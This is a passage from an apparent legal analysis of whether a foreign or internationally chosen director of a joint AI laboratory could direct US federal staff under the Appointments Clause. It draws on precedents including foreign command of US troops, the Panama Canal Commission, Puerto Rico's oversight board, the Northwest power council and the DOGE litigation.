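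Dellinger also relied on the President's power over diplomacy. A peacekeeping force depends on negotiations among the countries that send troops and the country that receives them, and its success may depend on the commander's nationality. He argued that Congress could not restrict the President in those negotiations. In his view, the bill was unconstitutional despite its waiver, because Congress may not attach conditions to a power that belongs to the President, even through its control of spending.

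Although nobody had asked whether the foreign commanders themselves needed an appointment under Article II, Dellinger addressed the question in the opinion's third footnote because one of his precedents concerned appointments. That precedent was the Justice Department's 1956 advice to President Dwight Eisenhower that he could make a Marine officer a temporary brigadier general without a selection board's recommendation. Dellinger wrote that the President's appointment power was "not at issue here", and that foreign nationals who commanded US troops at the President's request would perform "specific military functions, but would not be serving in federal offices".

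That is nearly all the Justice Department said on the point. The footnote cites a 1995 OLC memorandum about a defence bill and does not explain why the power to direct American troops in combat is not an office. Anyone who uses the opinion to defend an international AI director is relying on one sentence about a question the opinion did not set out to answer.

The department repeated its main argument under George W. Bush, in *Constitutional Issues Raised by Commerce, Justice and State Appropriations Bill* (2001). Since 1996 Congress had included a milder restriction in spending bills, which allowed UN peacekeeping missions to put US troops under foreign command or operational control only if the President's military advisers recommended it. OLC considered this unconstitutional too, reasoning that the President decides the command structure of deployed forces. The two opinions show that the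 view did not depend on party, but both were written by lawyers for the President, who have an institutional interest in reading presidential power broadly.

### Footnote 3 under the 2007 definition

The footnote is clearly right under Dellinger's employment test, because a Turkish or French general works for another government. But OLC dropped that test in 2007, so the footnote needs a different justification.

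Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 definition, the authority "to command military force on behalf of the Government" is sovereign power. A UN commander leads the mission as a whole on behalf of the UN, but the American units in it are still part of the US armed forces. An American who directed the same units would need an appointment, because the courts treat US military officers as officers under the Clause.

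The footnote must therefore depend on the requirement that an office be continuing. In 2007 OLC wrote that people with temporary or ad hoc authority, such as special diplomatic agents, hold no office "even if they temporarily exercise delegated sovereign authority". This describes a French general who directs an American brigade for one campaign, and probably the commanders of most UN missions.

Foreign command of a standing force is harder to defend as temporary. By 2001, American troops had served for almost twenty years in a multinational force that supervised the truce between Egypt and Israel in the Sinai, and its military commander was then a Canadian general. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as temporary because American units rotate every six to twelve months. But how often the troops rotate doesn't determine whether the commander's post is a continuing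 one.

A better defence is that the commander's post belongs to the international force, and that the commander has authority over Americans only because the President keeps choosing to lend it. This is persuasive if the President reconsiders that choice for each deployment, but would be less so if American units came under the commander automatically, year after year.

### The soldier who refused a UN cap

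In the summer of 1995 Michael New, an army medic, learned that his battalion would join a UN force in Macedonia. The magazine Chronicles reported that a Finnish brigadier general, Juha Engstrom, had operational command of the battalion there. The army ordered the soldiers to add a blue UN cap and shoulder patch to their uniforms. New thought that wearing them would signal a change of allegiance. On 10 October he appeared without them. His American battalion commander gave him a second chance to comply, and he refused. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge.

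New argued that the order was unlawful because the deployment behind it was unlawful. One of his reasons was that the deployment put him under a foreign officer who had not been appointed as the Appointments Clause requires.

The military judge declined to rule on the deployment, treating it as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. Chief Judge Crawford (2001) agreed in *United States v. New*, writing for the highest military appeals court. She upheld the uniform order separately, since uniforms plainly relate to military duty. Judge Andrew Effron added that courts-martial could not use the political question doctrine to avoid ruling on orders that violate a soldier's own rights. But he thought it would be dangerous to let them judge deployments, because they might disagree about whether the same order was legal.

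New then turned to the civilian courts. In *United States Ex Rel. New v. Rumsfeld*, Judge Friedman (2004) thought the military court was wrong to treat all New's objections as one challenge to the President's use of the armed forces. He considered each objection separately and decided the Appointments Clause claim on its merits, apparently the only such ruling on foreign commanders.

Friedman held that the UN officers were not officers of the United States. He thought it "dubious" that they exercised any power under US law. Even if they did, their authority was temporary, narrow and subject to terms set by the President, under a statute that allows him to lend the UN up to 1,000 military personnel for noncombatant work. Friedman relied on the military judge's finding that the American chain of command was intact. He refused to decide New's related claim that the President had given away his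 duty to command, because he considered it a political question.

Part of this reasoning has weakened since 2004, because *Lucia* and *Braidwood* confirmed that a supervised official can still be an officer. The President's control over a foreign commander therefore does not by itself take the commander outside the Clause. Friedman's argument from the temporary nature of the arrangement is stronger, because it comes directly from *Germaine*.

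The appeals court neither endorsed nor rejected Friedman's view of the Clause, so it remains one trial judge's opinion. Judge Williams (2006), in *United States ex rel. New v. Rumsfeld*, upheld the result because a soldier may not disobey an order and then make a court-martial decide whether the whole deployment is legal. Williams noted that courts had decided other Appointments Clause claims, including one about military judges, without treating them as political questions. He left open what should happen in "an otherwise properly framed civil suit".

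### How far the precedent reaches a civilian laboratory

If the director-general of the example project were a Canadian physicist who assigned tasks to several hundred Energy Department scientists, the arrangement would look much like a foreign commander's operational control of US troops, but there would be much less legal support for it.

The Justice Department relied mainly on the President's power as commander in chief, which does not extend to civilian scientists. Its argument from diplomacy applies better to the laboratory, since the President would negotiate the agreement that creates it. But Dellinger used that argument to protect the President's freedom to accept a foreign commander, and did not claim that the President and Congress could let other governments choose one. His reasoning may count against the example project. If the President must be free to choose who directs American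 personnel, a law that lets the member states choose by vote takes that freedom away.

The laboratory would also be permanent, or at least meant to last for many years. The director's post would continue after each director left, and the same staff might work under it for their whole careers. The best remaining justification for footnote 3 and the stronger half of Friedman's reasoning would therefore not apply to the laboratory.

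Just as important, the President can recall troops from a UN mission at any time. This makes operational control easy to reconcile with *Slaughter*, where the Supreme Court insisted that the President must be able to control those who use his power. If Congress wrote the director-general's authority into a statute, the President could not simply cancel it. If Congress instead let the President lend staff to the director-general and take them back at will, the arrangement would be much more like a UN troop deployment.

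A foreign general also has less power than the example project's director-general. The general can assign tasks, but the director-general might also hire and discipline staff, allocate computing time and control the budget. These extra powers resemble those over discipline, supplies and organisation that the United States refuses to give foreign commanders.

Soldiers and the laboratory's scientists also differ in where their duty to obey comes from. New disobeyed an order from his American battalion commander, and the court-martial convicted him under a provision about orders "issued by a member of the armed forces". A foreign general's instructions normally reach American soldiers through American officers, who make them binding under military law. At the laboratory, the director-general might give orders to federal scientists without going through a US official.

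The Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 provides a civilian parallel. As the Congressional Research Service explains, it lets the President make any federal officer or employee available to an international organisation, either to join its staff or to provide technical or scientific help. American scientists could probably work under a foreign director on that basis if the laboratory belonged to an international organisation. But the Act provides people for the organisation's own work, and does not put a foreign official in charge of a federal agency, its buildings and its money.

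### If the laboratory belonged to the Defense Department

Moving the project into the Defense Department would help most if military personnel did the work for a particular operation. Suppose American and allied cyber units under a British general's operational control trained a model together to protect their networks during a war. The President would be choosing a commander for US forces on a temporary mission, and the 1996 opinion would apply almost directly. The American units would already have their own officers, a separate reporting line and a US system of discipline.

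Dellinger's reasoning would help much less if the department employed civilian researchers in a permanent laboratory. He wrote about command of "U.S. forces" and missions "in the field", and he accepted that Congress may regulate the general framework of the military. Setting up a research laboratory looks more like part of that framework than like a battlefield decision. A decision to release a model to the public would be even further from military command.

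The Appointments Clause does not exempt the Defense Department either. Courts might be more reluctant to interfere with a military project, but Williams's opinion suggests they might still hear a case about who runs it.

The President's power to end the arrangement would be strongest if the project were inside the Defense Department. That would make the project easier to defend in court but less attractive to the other member states, because the President could withdraw the American staff whenever he disagreed with the director.

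## The Panama Canal Commission: foreign nationals appointed to run a US agency

The Panama Canal Commission, a civilian agency of the US government, ran the canal from 1979 to 1999 with Panamanian citizens on its board, and in its last ten years a Panamanian managed its daily operations. The Commission could not have relied on the best defence of foreign military command, that each mission is temporary, because it had a permanent staff and lasted two decades. The United States instead addressed the Appointments Clause more directly by having the President appoint the candidates Panama proposed.

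The Commission is the best evidence that a foreign citizen can lawfully run a federal agency. But in return, Panama had to accept US control of every board vote, and in 1989 the United States refused Panama's first choice to run the canal.

### What the treaty promised Panama

President Jimmy Carter and Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, signed the *Panama Canal Treaty* on 7 September 1977. The United States would operate the canal through an agency set up under US law until noon on 31 December 1999, when Panama would take over. The treaty let the United States set tolls, make and enforce rules for ships, and manage the workforce. Rulemaking and enforcement are standard examples of significant authority, so the people in charge of the agency probably needed a valid appointment.

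The agency's board would have five American and four Panamanian members. Panama would propose the Panamanians "for appointment to such positions by the United States". Until 1 January 1990, an American would head the agency as Administrator, with a Panamanian deputy. From then on, the Administrator would be a Panamanian proposed by Panama, and the deputy would be an American.

Panama had more control over the removal of its board members than over the removal of the Administrator. The United States had to agree if Panama asked it to remove one of them. If the United States wanted to remove one, the two governments were to consult first and try to reach agreement. Panama had no similar right to recall the Administrator. The treaty provided only that Panama would propose another Panamanian if the United States removed him.

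Congress wrote the appointments into US law in the Panama Canal Act of 1979. The official text on govinfo, the government's document site, gives the rules for the board, and govinfo also has those for the Administrator. Together with the treaty, they produced this arrangement:

| Post | Who proposed candidates | Who appointed | Senate consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five American board members | No foreign government | President | Required |
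| Four Panamanian board members | Panama | President | Not required |
| Administrator from 1990 | Panama | President | Required |
| Deputy Administrator from 1990 | No foreign government | President | Not required |

Under the Act, the board members and the Administrator all served at the pleasure of the President.

### How the United States kept control

Carter (1979), in *Panama Canal Act of 1979 Statement on Signing H.R. 111 Into Law*, described the Commission as a US agency "in which Panama will have a minority voice". A five-to-four American majority would not have guaranteed that Panama stayed in the minority on every vote, since one American could have sided with the Panamanians. The Heritage Foundation's analysis of the treaty's terms, *Panama*, had made its assessment of the American majority conditional on the American members voting together.

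The Act required the American members to vote as the Secretary of Defense or his representative on the board directed. The board also could not do business unless Americans made up a majority of the members present. Three of the Americans had to come from outside the government. From 1996 the law stated that these three should bring an "independent perspective" to the Commission, but they still had to vote as directed.

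The Defense Department's control went beyond the board. The Commission belonged to the executive branch, and the President exercised his authority over it through the Secretary of Defense, according to the Act's text in OpenJurist's *Title 22*. If someone attacked the canal or the President thought its security was at risk, he could order the Administrator to follow the directions of the US military officer responsible for defending it. After 1990, an American officer could therefore give orders to a Panamanian civilian, the reverse of the arrangement on UN missions.

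The board had legal power over the agency. As originally passed, the Act placed the Commission "under the general supervision of the Board", according to govinfo. Later amendments let the board adopt bylaws and set the Administrator's pay.

A second body, the Consultative Committee, had equal numbers of American and Panamanian representatives. It discussed tolls, training and employment. Under the Act, as reproduced on govinfo, it had "no authority to direct the Commission" or any other US agency. Congress therefore gave legal power to the body the United States controlled and made the evenly divided committee advisory.

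### Four board members without Senate confirmation

In January 1980 Carter announced his choices for the first board. The White House announcement distinguished the five Americans, whom he would nominate for Senate confirmation, from the four Panamanians (The American Presidency Project, *Appointments and Nominations to the Panama Canal Commission Supervisory Board*, 1980). The Senate later confirmed the Americans (The Christian Science Monitor, *Senate OKs Carter team for Panama Canal panel*).

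Unlike the other members of the Commission, the Panamanians were appointed without Senate consent. The main question under the Appointments Clause is whether their appointments were valid, which they were only if the Panamanians were inferior officers or not officers at all.

Senator James Allen had tried to remove the difference with an amendment to the treaty that would have required the Senate to confirm every member of the board. On 6 April 1978 the Senate voted 53 to 25 to table the amendment, which killed it without a direct vote on its merits (Voteview, 1978). The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought the Clause required, because some may simply have wanted to avoid reopening a treaty that had taken thirteen years to negotiate.

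The four Panamanians seem to fit the later *Edmond* test for inferior officers fairly well. They could not make a final decision on their own, because the American bloc could defeat anything they proposed. The President could also dismiss them, and he exercised his authority over the Commission through a Senate-confirmed department head.

However, the Panamanian members had the same votes as the Americans on a board that supervised an Administrator who needed Senate confirmation. It is odd to call someone an inferior officer if he helps supervise an official whom the Senate had to confirm. The reply to this objection depends almost entirely on the rule that the American members had to vote as the Secretary of Defense directed. Without that rule, four Panamanians and one dissenting American could have decided the agency's policy against the Secretary's wishes, and it would have been much harder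 to defend appointing the Panamanians without the Senate.

Opponents of the treaty mostly fought about property. According to the appeals court's opinion on Justia, sixty House members sued because they thought both chambers of Congress had to approve the transfer of the canal. Carter's signing statement raised technical objections to the Act's provisions on property and payments, but not to those on appointments. No court appears to have ruled on the Panamanian members' status, so the Commission shows what the President and Congress were willing to do but does not provide a judicial precedent.

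Article VI of the Constitution requires all executive officers to swear to support the Constitution, but the Panama Canal Act required board members to swear only that they would discharge their duties faithfully. If the Panamanian members were officers, the Act's oath alone was probably not enough to satisfy Article VI. The Act also anticipated that some board members would hold paid posts in Panama's government, and they might have found an oath to the US Constitution awkward.

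### The President refuses Panama's candidate

General Manuel Noriega controlled Panama as the change of Administrator approached. The United States had indicted him on drug charges, and his government had annulled the presidential election of May 1989. In June, the Senate declared in a non-binding resolution that it would not consent to a new Administrator until Panama had a democratically elected government (*The World*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

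Noriega's government nevertheless nominated his friend Thomas Duque. President George H. W. Bush rejected him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canal to Be Put in Panamanian's Hands as Scheduled*. On 5 December, White House press secretary Fitzwater (1989) announced that the Panamanian deputy, Fernando Manfredo, would become Acting Administrator on 1 January. The United States would not appoint a permanent Administrator until Panama had a legitimate government to propose one.

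The Commission's former chairman, William Gianelli, had wanted the new American deputy to run the canal until tensions eased. Bush had refused Panama's candidate, but he kept to the treaty's timetable for putting a Panamanian in charge, even after US troops invaded Panama on 20 December.

Gilberto Guardia took the oath as permanent Administrator on 20 September 1990. *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Popadiuk on the President's Meeting* (1990) called him "the first non-U.S. citizen to head a U.S. Government Agency". Guardia, his American deputy and Panama's vice president met Bush on 21 September.

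The episode shows that the President could refuse a candidate Panama proposed, but not how broad that power was. Bush said he refused because Panama had no legitimate government that could make a valid proposal. He did not have to decide whether he could reject a qualified candidate from a friendly, recognised government, a situation the treaty did not expressly address.

Newspaper reports of the time reflect the ambiguity. The Los Angeles Times wrote in June 1989 that Panama would appoint the Administrator, subject to the Senate's approval. In December, its *Canal Nominee Spurned by Bush* reported that Panama would choose the Administrator and the President would appoint him. Two weeks later the paper wrote that Panama would recommend a candidate to the President, which is the only version that clearly leaves the President a choice.

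### Citizenship and federal office

The Constitution requires the President, senators and representatives to be citizens, but the Appointments Clause has no such rule for officers. The Constitution therefore did not bar Guardia's appointment because of his nationality, and the President and Congress clearly assumed this when they agreed to put a Panamanian in the job.

Congress can still require citizenship by statute. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress's power to create offices includes setting "reasonable and relevant qualifications" for them. The Panama Canal Act required the Commission's ombudsman to be a US citizen until Congress dropped the rule in 1996, according to govinfo.

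Other laws can exclude a foreign director without mentioning the post. Congress has long used annual spending laws to stop agencies from paying most non-citizens who work in the continental United States, although it can make exceptions. This restriction did not affect the Administrator, who worked in Panama, but it could affect the foreign head of a laboratory in the United States. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, also generally limits access to classified information to US citizens. An agency may give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States could share with that person's government. A director who could not read the security assessments of the laboratory's models would struggle to run the laboratory.

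Divided loyalty is a further problem. The Constitution's foreign emoluments clause bars anyone who holds a US office of profit or trust from accepting a post or payment from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. This became a practical concern as the handover approached, because Panama was creating the Panama Canal Authority and it made sense for one person to lead both it and the Commission during the transition.

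In 1997 Congress consented to this on the condition that the Administrator take no pay from Panama beyond expenses. It also exempted him from the foreign-agent registration law and parts of the conflict-of-interest rules. These exceptions suggest that Congress regarded the Administrator as holding a US office and subject to its restrictions. The director of a shared laboratory might need similar permission to keep a post at a national research institute in their home country.

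### Could a treaty oblige the President to appoint the partner's choice?

The Administrator had to be Panamanian, which left a President more than two million people to choose from. Panama also had to propose the candidate, which narrowed the field much more, possibly to one name at a time.

A treaty requiring that the President "shall appoint" whomever the partner proposed would probably be unconstitutional. The partner would make the choice and the President would only formalize it, so voters who disliked the appointment could not fairly blame him. For an office that needs Senate consent, the treaty would also have to commit senators to approve people before knowing who they were. Approval of the treaty by an earlier President and Senate would not cure this, because the branches may not waive the Appointments Clause by agreement. Four justices also explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that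 a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

A defender could answer that such a promise binds the United States only towards the other country, so the President could still refuse and accept the diplomatic consequences, as with a World Court ruling. This is plausible if US law leaves him free to refuse. The Panama Canal Act probably did, because its provisions for appointing the board and the Administrator gave the President that power without mentioning Panama's proposals. The promise would be much harder to defend if Congress made it a statutory command.

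Under the Panama arrangement, only Panama could propose people, but the President could refuse them, at least in some circumstances, so his role fell between a free choice and a duty to appoint. If *Braidwood* leaves room for outsiders to help select candidates, that power to refuse might be enough to satisfy the Appointments Clause. Under Barr's stricter 1989 view of binding lists, it probably would not be.

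A power to refuse a candidate can also have little practical effect. If the partner keeps proposing the same person, the post stays empty until one side gives in. Bush avoided this pressure because he could put Manfredo in charge for as long as he needed. A President who could not name an acting head or ask for other candidates would find it much harder to keep refusing.

The treaty's rule on removing board members raises a similar difficulty. Panama could have its members dismissed at any time, so they had good reason to follow its instructions even though they formally served at the President's pleasure. This did little harm because the Americans could win every board vote. It would be much more serious if a partner government could force the President to dismiss the person running the agency, but the treaty did not give Panama that power over the Administrator.

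## Puerto Rico's oversight board and interstate councils: authority from another government

The foreigners who helped run the Panama Canal Commission held US appointments, but a director-general elected by the member states of an AI laboratory would not. A defender could argue that the director-general needs no US appointment because the Appointments Clause covers only officers "of the United States". On this view, the director-general would be an officer of an international organisation, acting under its charter much as a governor acts under a state constitution.

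Judge Friedman came close to this view when he doubted that UN commanders exercise any power under US law, but he did not rely on that doubt alone. Courts have examined it more fully in domestic disputes where officials claimed to act for a territory or a group of states.

### The board that controls Puerto Rico's budget

Puerto Rico's public debt rose from $39.2 billion in 2005 to $71 billion in 2016. Federal law kept the territory out of the bankruptcy system for local governments and invalidated the territory's own debt-restructuring statutes. In 2016 Congress gave Puerto Rico access to bankruptcy and created a Financial Oversight and Management Board. The President appoints the board's seven voting members without Senate consent and must choose six from lists that congressional leaders prepare.

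The board can impose a budget on Puerto Rico, stop local laws from taking effect, control new borrowing and issue subpoenas. It can also file for bankruptcy on the territory's behalf. After it did so, several creditors argued that its members were federal officers who needed Senate confirmation. A federal appeals court agreed because the members held continuing posts and exercised significant authority under a federal statute.

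In the Supreme Court's *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment, LLC* (2020), all nine justices voted to reverse that decision. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for seven of them, accepted that the Clause applies in Puerto Rico. But he distinguished federal officers from officers "exercising power of some other government", and he placed the board members in the second group because their duties were "primarily local". He considered several features together:

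- The statute's stated purpose was to restore Puerto Rico's finances.
- The board represents Puerto Rico in bankruptcy, not the United States.
- Its budget powers cover Puerto Rico's spending, not federal spending.
- Puerto Rico pays its expenses, including staff salaries.
- Its subpoenas rest on Puerto Rican law, and only Puerto Rico's courts can enforce them.

Breyer also relied on history. The First Congress let voters in the Northwest Territory elect a lower house and let the territory's governor appoint magistrates, although the Clause permits neither method for federal officers. The governor needed Senate confirmation, and he had federal duties, including relations with Native American tribes, as well as local ones.

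The statute declared that the board was not a federal agency, but Breyer thought this showed only what Congress intended. He also thought it did not matter that the board's actions might affect the whole country, because a big city's bankruptcy can do that too. He cited Detroit's, which restructured $18 billion of debt.

Justice Thomas agreed with the result but called the "primarily local" test "amorphous". He would have asked only whether the board's members used Congress's separate power over territories or the powers of the national government. Justice Sotomayor doubted that Congress could still create officers for Puerto Rico's government after the island gained self-government in the 1950s. She accepted the result because no party had raised the point.

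Breyer's phrase "some other government" seems broad enough to include an international organisation, but his reasoning is narrower. He tied the exemption to two constitutional provisions that let Congress set up local governments, one for the District of Columbia and one for the territories. No similar provision lets Congress set up an international government, and Congress has no comparable history of doing so. Thomas's test would not help the example project much either, since a statute requiring federal scientists to obey a council uses national power.

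### State appointees with a veto over a federal agency

The best judicial support for the charter argument comes from a dispute about electricity planning in the Pacific Northwest. The Bonneville Power Administration, part of the Department of Energy, sells power from federal dams there. In 1980 Congress let it acquire new sources of power but gave the region's states a say in its choices. The governors of Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana each appoint two members of a planning council, and Bonneville's acquisitions must be consistent with the council's regional plan.

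If the council finds that a major acquisition conflicts with the plan, Bonneville may proceed only if it decides that it needs the electricity and if Congress specifically authorises the spending. Bonneville also needs the council's approval to sell additional electricity to certain large industrial customers.

In 1979, before the bill passed, the Justice Department told Congress that the council's members would be federal officers. GAO (1979), the audit office that works for Congress, thought the department had not fully examined the question. The council was a regional body that could only approve or block what Bonneville proposed, whereas the Federal Election Commission in *Buckley* was a federal body that could act on its own initiative. GAO suggested removing the doubt by letting the Secretary of Energy override the council after a hearing.

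Home builders later challenged the council's energy standards for new houses. The Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 for the council in *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning* (1986). Judge Alfred Goodwin wrote for the majority that the council's members did not act under federal law, because Congress had only consented to an agreement among the states. State law governed their appointment and pay, and the council would not exist without state legislation. He added that federal agencies already follow rules made elsewhere, such as state pollution standards.

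The council of an AI project could make nearly the same argument. The member governments would create it by agreement and choose its delegates, and Congress would only consent. But states have a recognised place in the constitutional system that foreign governments lack. For example, the Constitution lets states make agreements with each other if Congress consents.

Judge Robert Beezer's dissent raises more problems for the example project. He pointed out that a state pollution law applies to federal and private facilities alike, whereas the council existed only to guide a federal agency. He thought Congress could "perhaps" hand the region's power system to the states entirely, but could not keep Bonneville as a federal agency and let a state-appointed body control it, even in part.

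The federal government supported the council in court but would not defend Goodwin's broad reasoning. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in December 1986, argued that the building standards were lawful because they were only recommendations. It said that letting state appointees overrule a US officer raised "substantial constitutional questions", but that the case could be decided without answering them. The council had not yet used its vetoes.

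The Justice Department also noted that the Constitutional Convention had rejected a proposal to let Congress authorize state governors to appoint federal officers. Gouverneur Morris objected that the states could then say, "You shall be viceroys but we will be viceroys over you". His objection applies at least as strongly to foreign governments.

### The airport board that Congress controlled

Until 1987 the federal government ran Washington's National and Dulles airports. It then leased them for fifty years to a regional authority, created by Virginia and the District of Columbia, that could borrow money for improvements. Some members of Congress feared that the authority would move flights from National, close to the Capitol, to distant Dulles. Congress therefore made the transfer conditional on creating a Board of Review that could veto the authority's budget, bonds, regulations, master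 plan and choice of chief executive.

The board consisted of nine members of Congress, supposedly serving "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users. The authority's directors appointed them from lists that congressional leaders supplied. Residents under National's flight paths sued after the board allowed a plan to expand the airport.

The authority argued that state law had created the board, so the board used no federal power. The Justice Department supported the authority and denied that Congress had mandated the board's creation. Six Supreme Court justices rejected this argument in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Congress had initiated the board, specified its powers in detail and controlled its membership, and the board's purpose was to protect a federal interest in the airports. The justices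 concluded that the board exercised federal power as an agent of Congress, which violated the separation of powers.

The case is not a direct precedent for an AI council. The justices expressly did not rule on the Appointments Clause, as Breyer stressed in 2020. They were worried about Congress keeping control for its own members, and a council chosen by foreign governments would give Congress no such control.

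Still, the decision weakens two arguments for the Northwest council. Goodwin gave great weight to the council's basis in state law, and GAO had distinguished a power to block from a power to act. The airport board also had a basis in state law, and its main power was a veto, but the justices still treated it as federal.

Goodwin had also reasoned that the Clause keeps Congress from taking power from the President, which had not happened in the Northwest. But the Clause is also meant to prevent "the diffusion of the appointment power", according to *Ryder v. United States*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision that the Office of Legal Counsel quoted in its 2007 opinion. Letting a dozen governments elect the head of a US agency would spread that power widely, even if Congress gained none of it.

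### How an AI council compares

An alternative to the example project is a separate laboratory, founded by treaty, that employs its own scientists and spends contributions from all its members. Judging from the domestic cases, a court might compare the project and the laboratory on four points.

*Aurelius* shows that Congress can create a post by statute without making it a federal office, so a US statute would not automatically defeat either design. A court would probably look at who really designed the council. The Justice Department doubted that the Northwest council came from a genuine agreement among the states, because Congress had dictated its terms in detail. The same criticism would apply if Congress wrote the AI council's rules and then invited other countries to join. The council would have a much better claim to powers of its own if the governments negotiated its charter together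 and could continue it without the United States.

In the example project, the director-general would control money that Congress appropriated to a federal agency, whereas a separate laboratory would spend its own budget, even if much of it came from the US government. Beezer's dissent offers some support for treating the two differently. He wrote that federal education grants become, in effect, state money once a state receives them, and that the officials who spend them do not decide how large the grants are. A US contribution to an international laboratory could work the same way if Congress fixed the amount, but not if the council could set the amount and oblige the Treasury to pay it.

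The example project's weakest point is that its director-general would assign and discipline federal scientists. Neither Puerto Rico's board nor the Northwest council has that much authority. The board can overrule the island's governor, but its budget powers do not extend to federal agencies. The council can block some of Bonneville's decisions, but it does not run the agency day to day. In a separate laboratory, the scientists would work for the organisation and follow the director-general's orders under its charter and their contracts.

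Under *Aurelius*, another government's official does not become a federal officer just because a decision, such as releasing a model, could affect the whole country. The law that compels people to obey the decision matters more. An order to stop a training run at a separate laboratory would bind the organisation's own staff. But if the council could demand records from a private American data centre, and a federal court had to enforce the demand, the council would be relying on US law, as Yoo said the chemical weapons inspectors did.

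### Why separation has to be real

In *Aurelius*, Breyer drew a "rough analogy" with two cases about judges in the District of Columbia. In 1933 the Supreme Court held that the District's judges had the salary protection of federal judges, because their courts used the judicial power of the United States. Congress later moved most local cases to separate courts whose judges served fifteen-year terms. In *Palmore v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that those judges did not need life tenure.

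Congress had changed the work of the courts as well as their name. It could make a similar change for an AI project by moving the laboratory out of the Energy Department and giving it its own staff, budget and legal identity.

A separate laboratory could probably operate on leased federal property. The 1991 decision struck down the airport review board but did not bar the regional authority from running federally owned airports. Governors and the District's mayor chose most of that authority's directors. The legal risk would grow if Congress made the lease conditional on a second body that could veto the laboratory's work, especially if Congress also controlled that body's membership.

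Separation would not exempt everything the director-general did from the Clause. Breyer wrote that Congress could not avoid the Clause by adding many local duties to a federal officer's job. If the director-general of an international laboratory also licensed American companies' models under a US statute, that work would probably require a US appointment, however much time the director-general spent on the laboratory.

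Congress could prepare for a loss in court, as it did in the Northwest. Under the 1980 Act, if a court rejects the governors' appointments, the Secretary of Energy must set up the council as a federal agency and appoint its members on the governors' recommendation. A similar provision could keep an AI laboratory open after a successful lawsuit against its director's appointment. But the Justice Department treated the Northwest fallback as evidence that the council resembled a federal agency, because the Secretary's appointees would have the same powers. A court could draw the same conclusion about an international director-general if a US appointee could take over the job with the same powers.

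## Elon Musk and DOGE: directing federal staff without an office

Legislation had created the posts on Puerto Rico's oversight board and the Northwest power council, so the courts had to decide only which government those posts belonged to. In 2025 federal employees, states and nonprofit groups sued, alleging that the businessman Elon Musk was using a body called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to order agencies to dismiss staff, cancel grants and shut down. The government replied that Musk held no office and that the Appointments Clause does not apply to someone without one. An international director whose post exists only in an agreement among governments could make the same argument.

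### What Musk and DOGE allegedly did

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025. He renamed an existing White House technology office and set up a temporary organisation inside it, due to end on 4 July 2026. The order mostly concerned software and computer systems, but five more orders by late February gave DOGE a part in decisions about hiring, regulation and spending.

Officially, Musk did not run DOGE. The government classed him as a special government employee, a temporary category limited to 130 days a year. After five weeks, the White House disclosed that a little-known official, Amy Gleason, was DOGE's acting administrator, as Bernard Bell recounts in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026).

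Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the allegations of fourteen states in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025). The states said Musk controlled an email that offered more than two million federal workers pay until September if they resigned by 6 February. DOGE announced on 7 February that it had ended 199 contracts. When the acting Treasury Secretary refused to halt certain payments, DOGE staff allegedly threatened him with legal consequences. He was soon on leave, and DOGE had full access to the system that pays Social Security benefits and tax refunds. Managers at the Labor Department allegedly told employees dealing with DOGE to "do whatever they ask".

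The most serious allegations concerned the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid. The states alleged that Musk phoned its officials to demand access to the building for his staff and threatened to call federal marshals when they resisted. DOGE staff then handed the agency's acting leaders a list of 58 people to put on leave, nearly all of them senior career officials. A day later the agency put almost all of its workforce on leave. Musk wrote online that he and his colleagues had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the woodchipper".

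He also said he had asked Trump several times whether he was sure about closing the agency, and that Trump had said yes. The states cited this as evidence of Musk's role, but it also supports the government's case because it suggests that the President made the decision.

### The government's two defences

The government said that Musk only gave advice and that agency officials made the decisions. The Justice Department told the Maryland court that "USAID leadership" was responsible for what the plaintiffs challenged, according to Michigan Public (2025). Presidents since Andrew Jackson have relied on informal advisers without asking Congress, and an adviser may have great influence without any legal power.

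The other defence would apply even if every allegation were true. The Clause covers offices "established by Law", and Congress had never created a post for Musk or given him any powers. The government argued that the Clause depends only on the authority a person has by law, so Musk could not be an officer even if he directed agencies in practice.

### Judge Chuang's injunction

Twenty-six current and recently dismissed USAID employees and contractors sued in Maryland. On 18 March 2025 Judge Theodore Chuang granted them a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial. He wrote that the evidence "presently favors the conclusion" that Musk had decided to close the agency's headquarters and website without authority. He also thought Musk had probably been acting as DOGE's administrator, with enough power to need Senate confirmation.

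In a passage quoted by CBS News, Chuang worried that if the adviser defence succeeded, advisers could bypass appointed officers and use power across the government. He wrote that the Clause would then become "nothing more than a technical formality".

Chuang's order left DOGE in place at USAID. *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (The Fiscal Times, 2025) reported that the order barred DOGE from firing employees, closing buildings or ending contracts there without permission from an official with legal authority at the agency. In effect, DOGE could still propose cuts, but such an official had to adopt them first.

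The injunction lasted only days and has had no effect since March 2025. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended it briefly on 25 March and then, on 28 March, for the length of the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. In June the court put the appeal on hold. Chuang had based the injunction on an early view of the evidence, from an incomplete record.

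### Judge Chutkan's rulings

In Washington, the government asked Chutkan to dismiss the states' case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Chutkan ruled on 27 May 2025 that they would, but she did not find that Musk had in fact run the agencies.

Assuming the allegations were true, Chutkan thought Musk's position was continuing because someone else could succeed him as DOGE's leader and DOGE as a whole had no end date, although its temporary organisation did. The defence that Musk was only an adviser failed for now because the states alleged that he gave orders, briefed Trump only "as needed" and acted without consulting the White House first.

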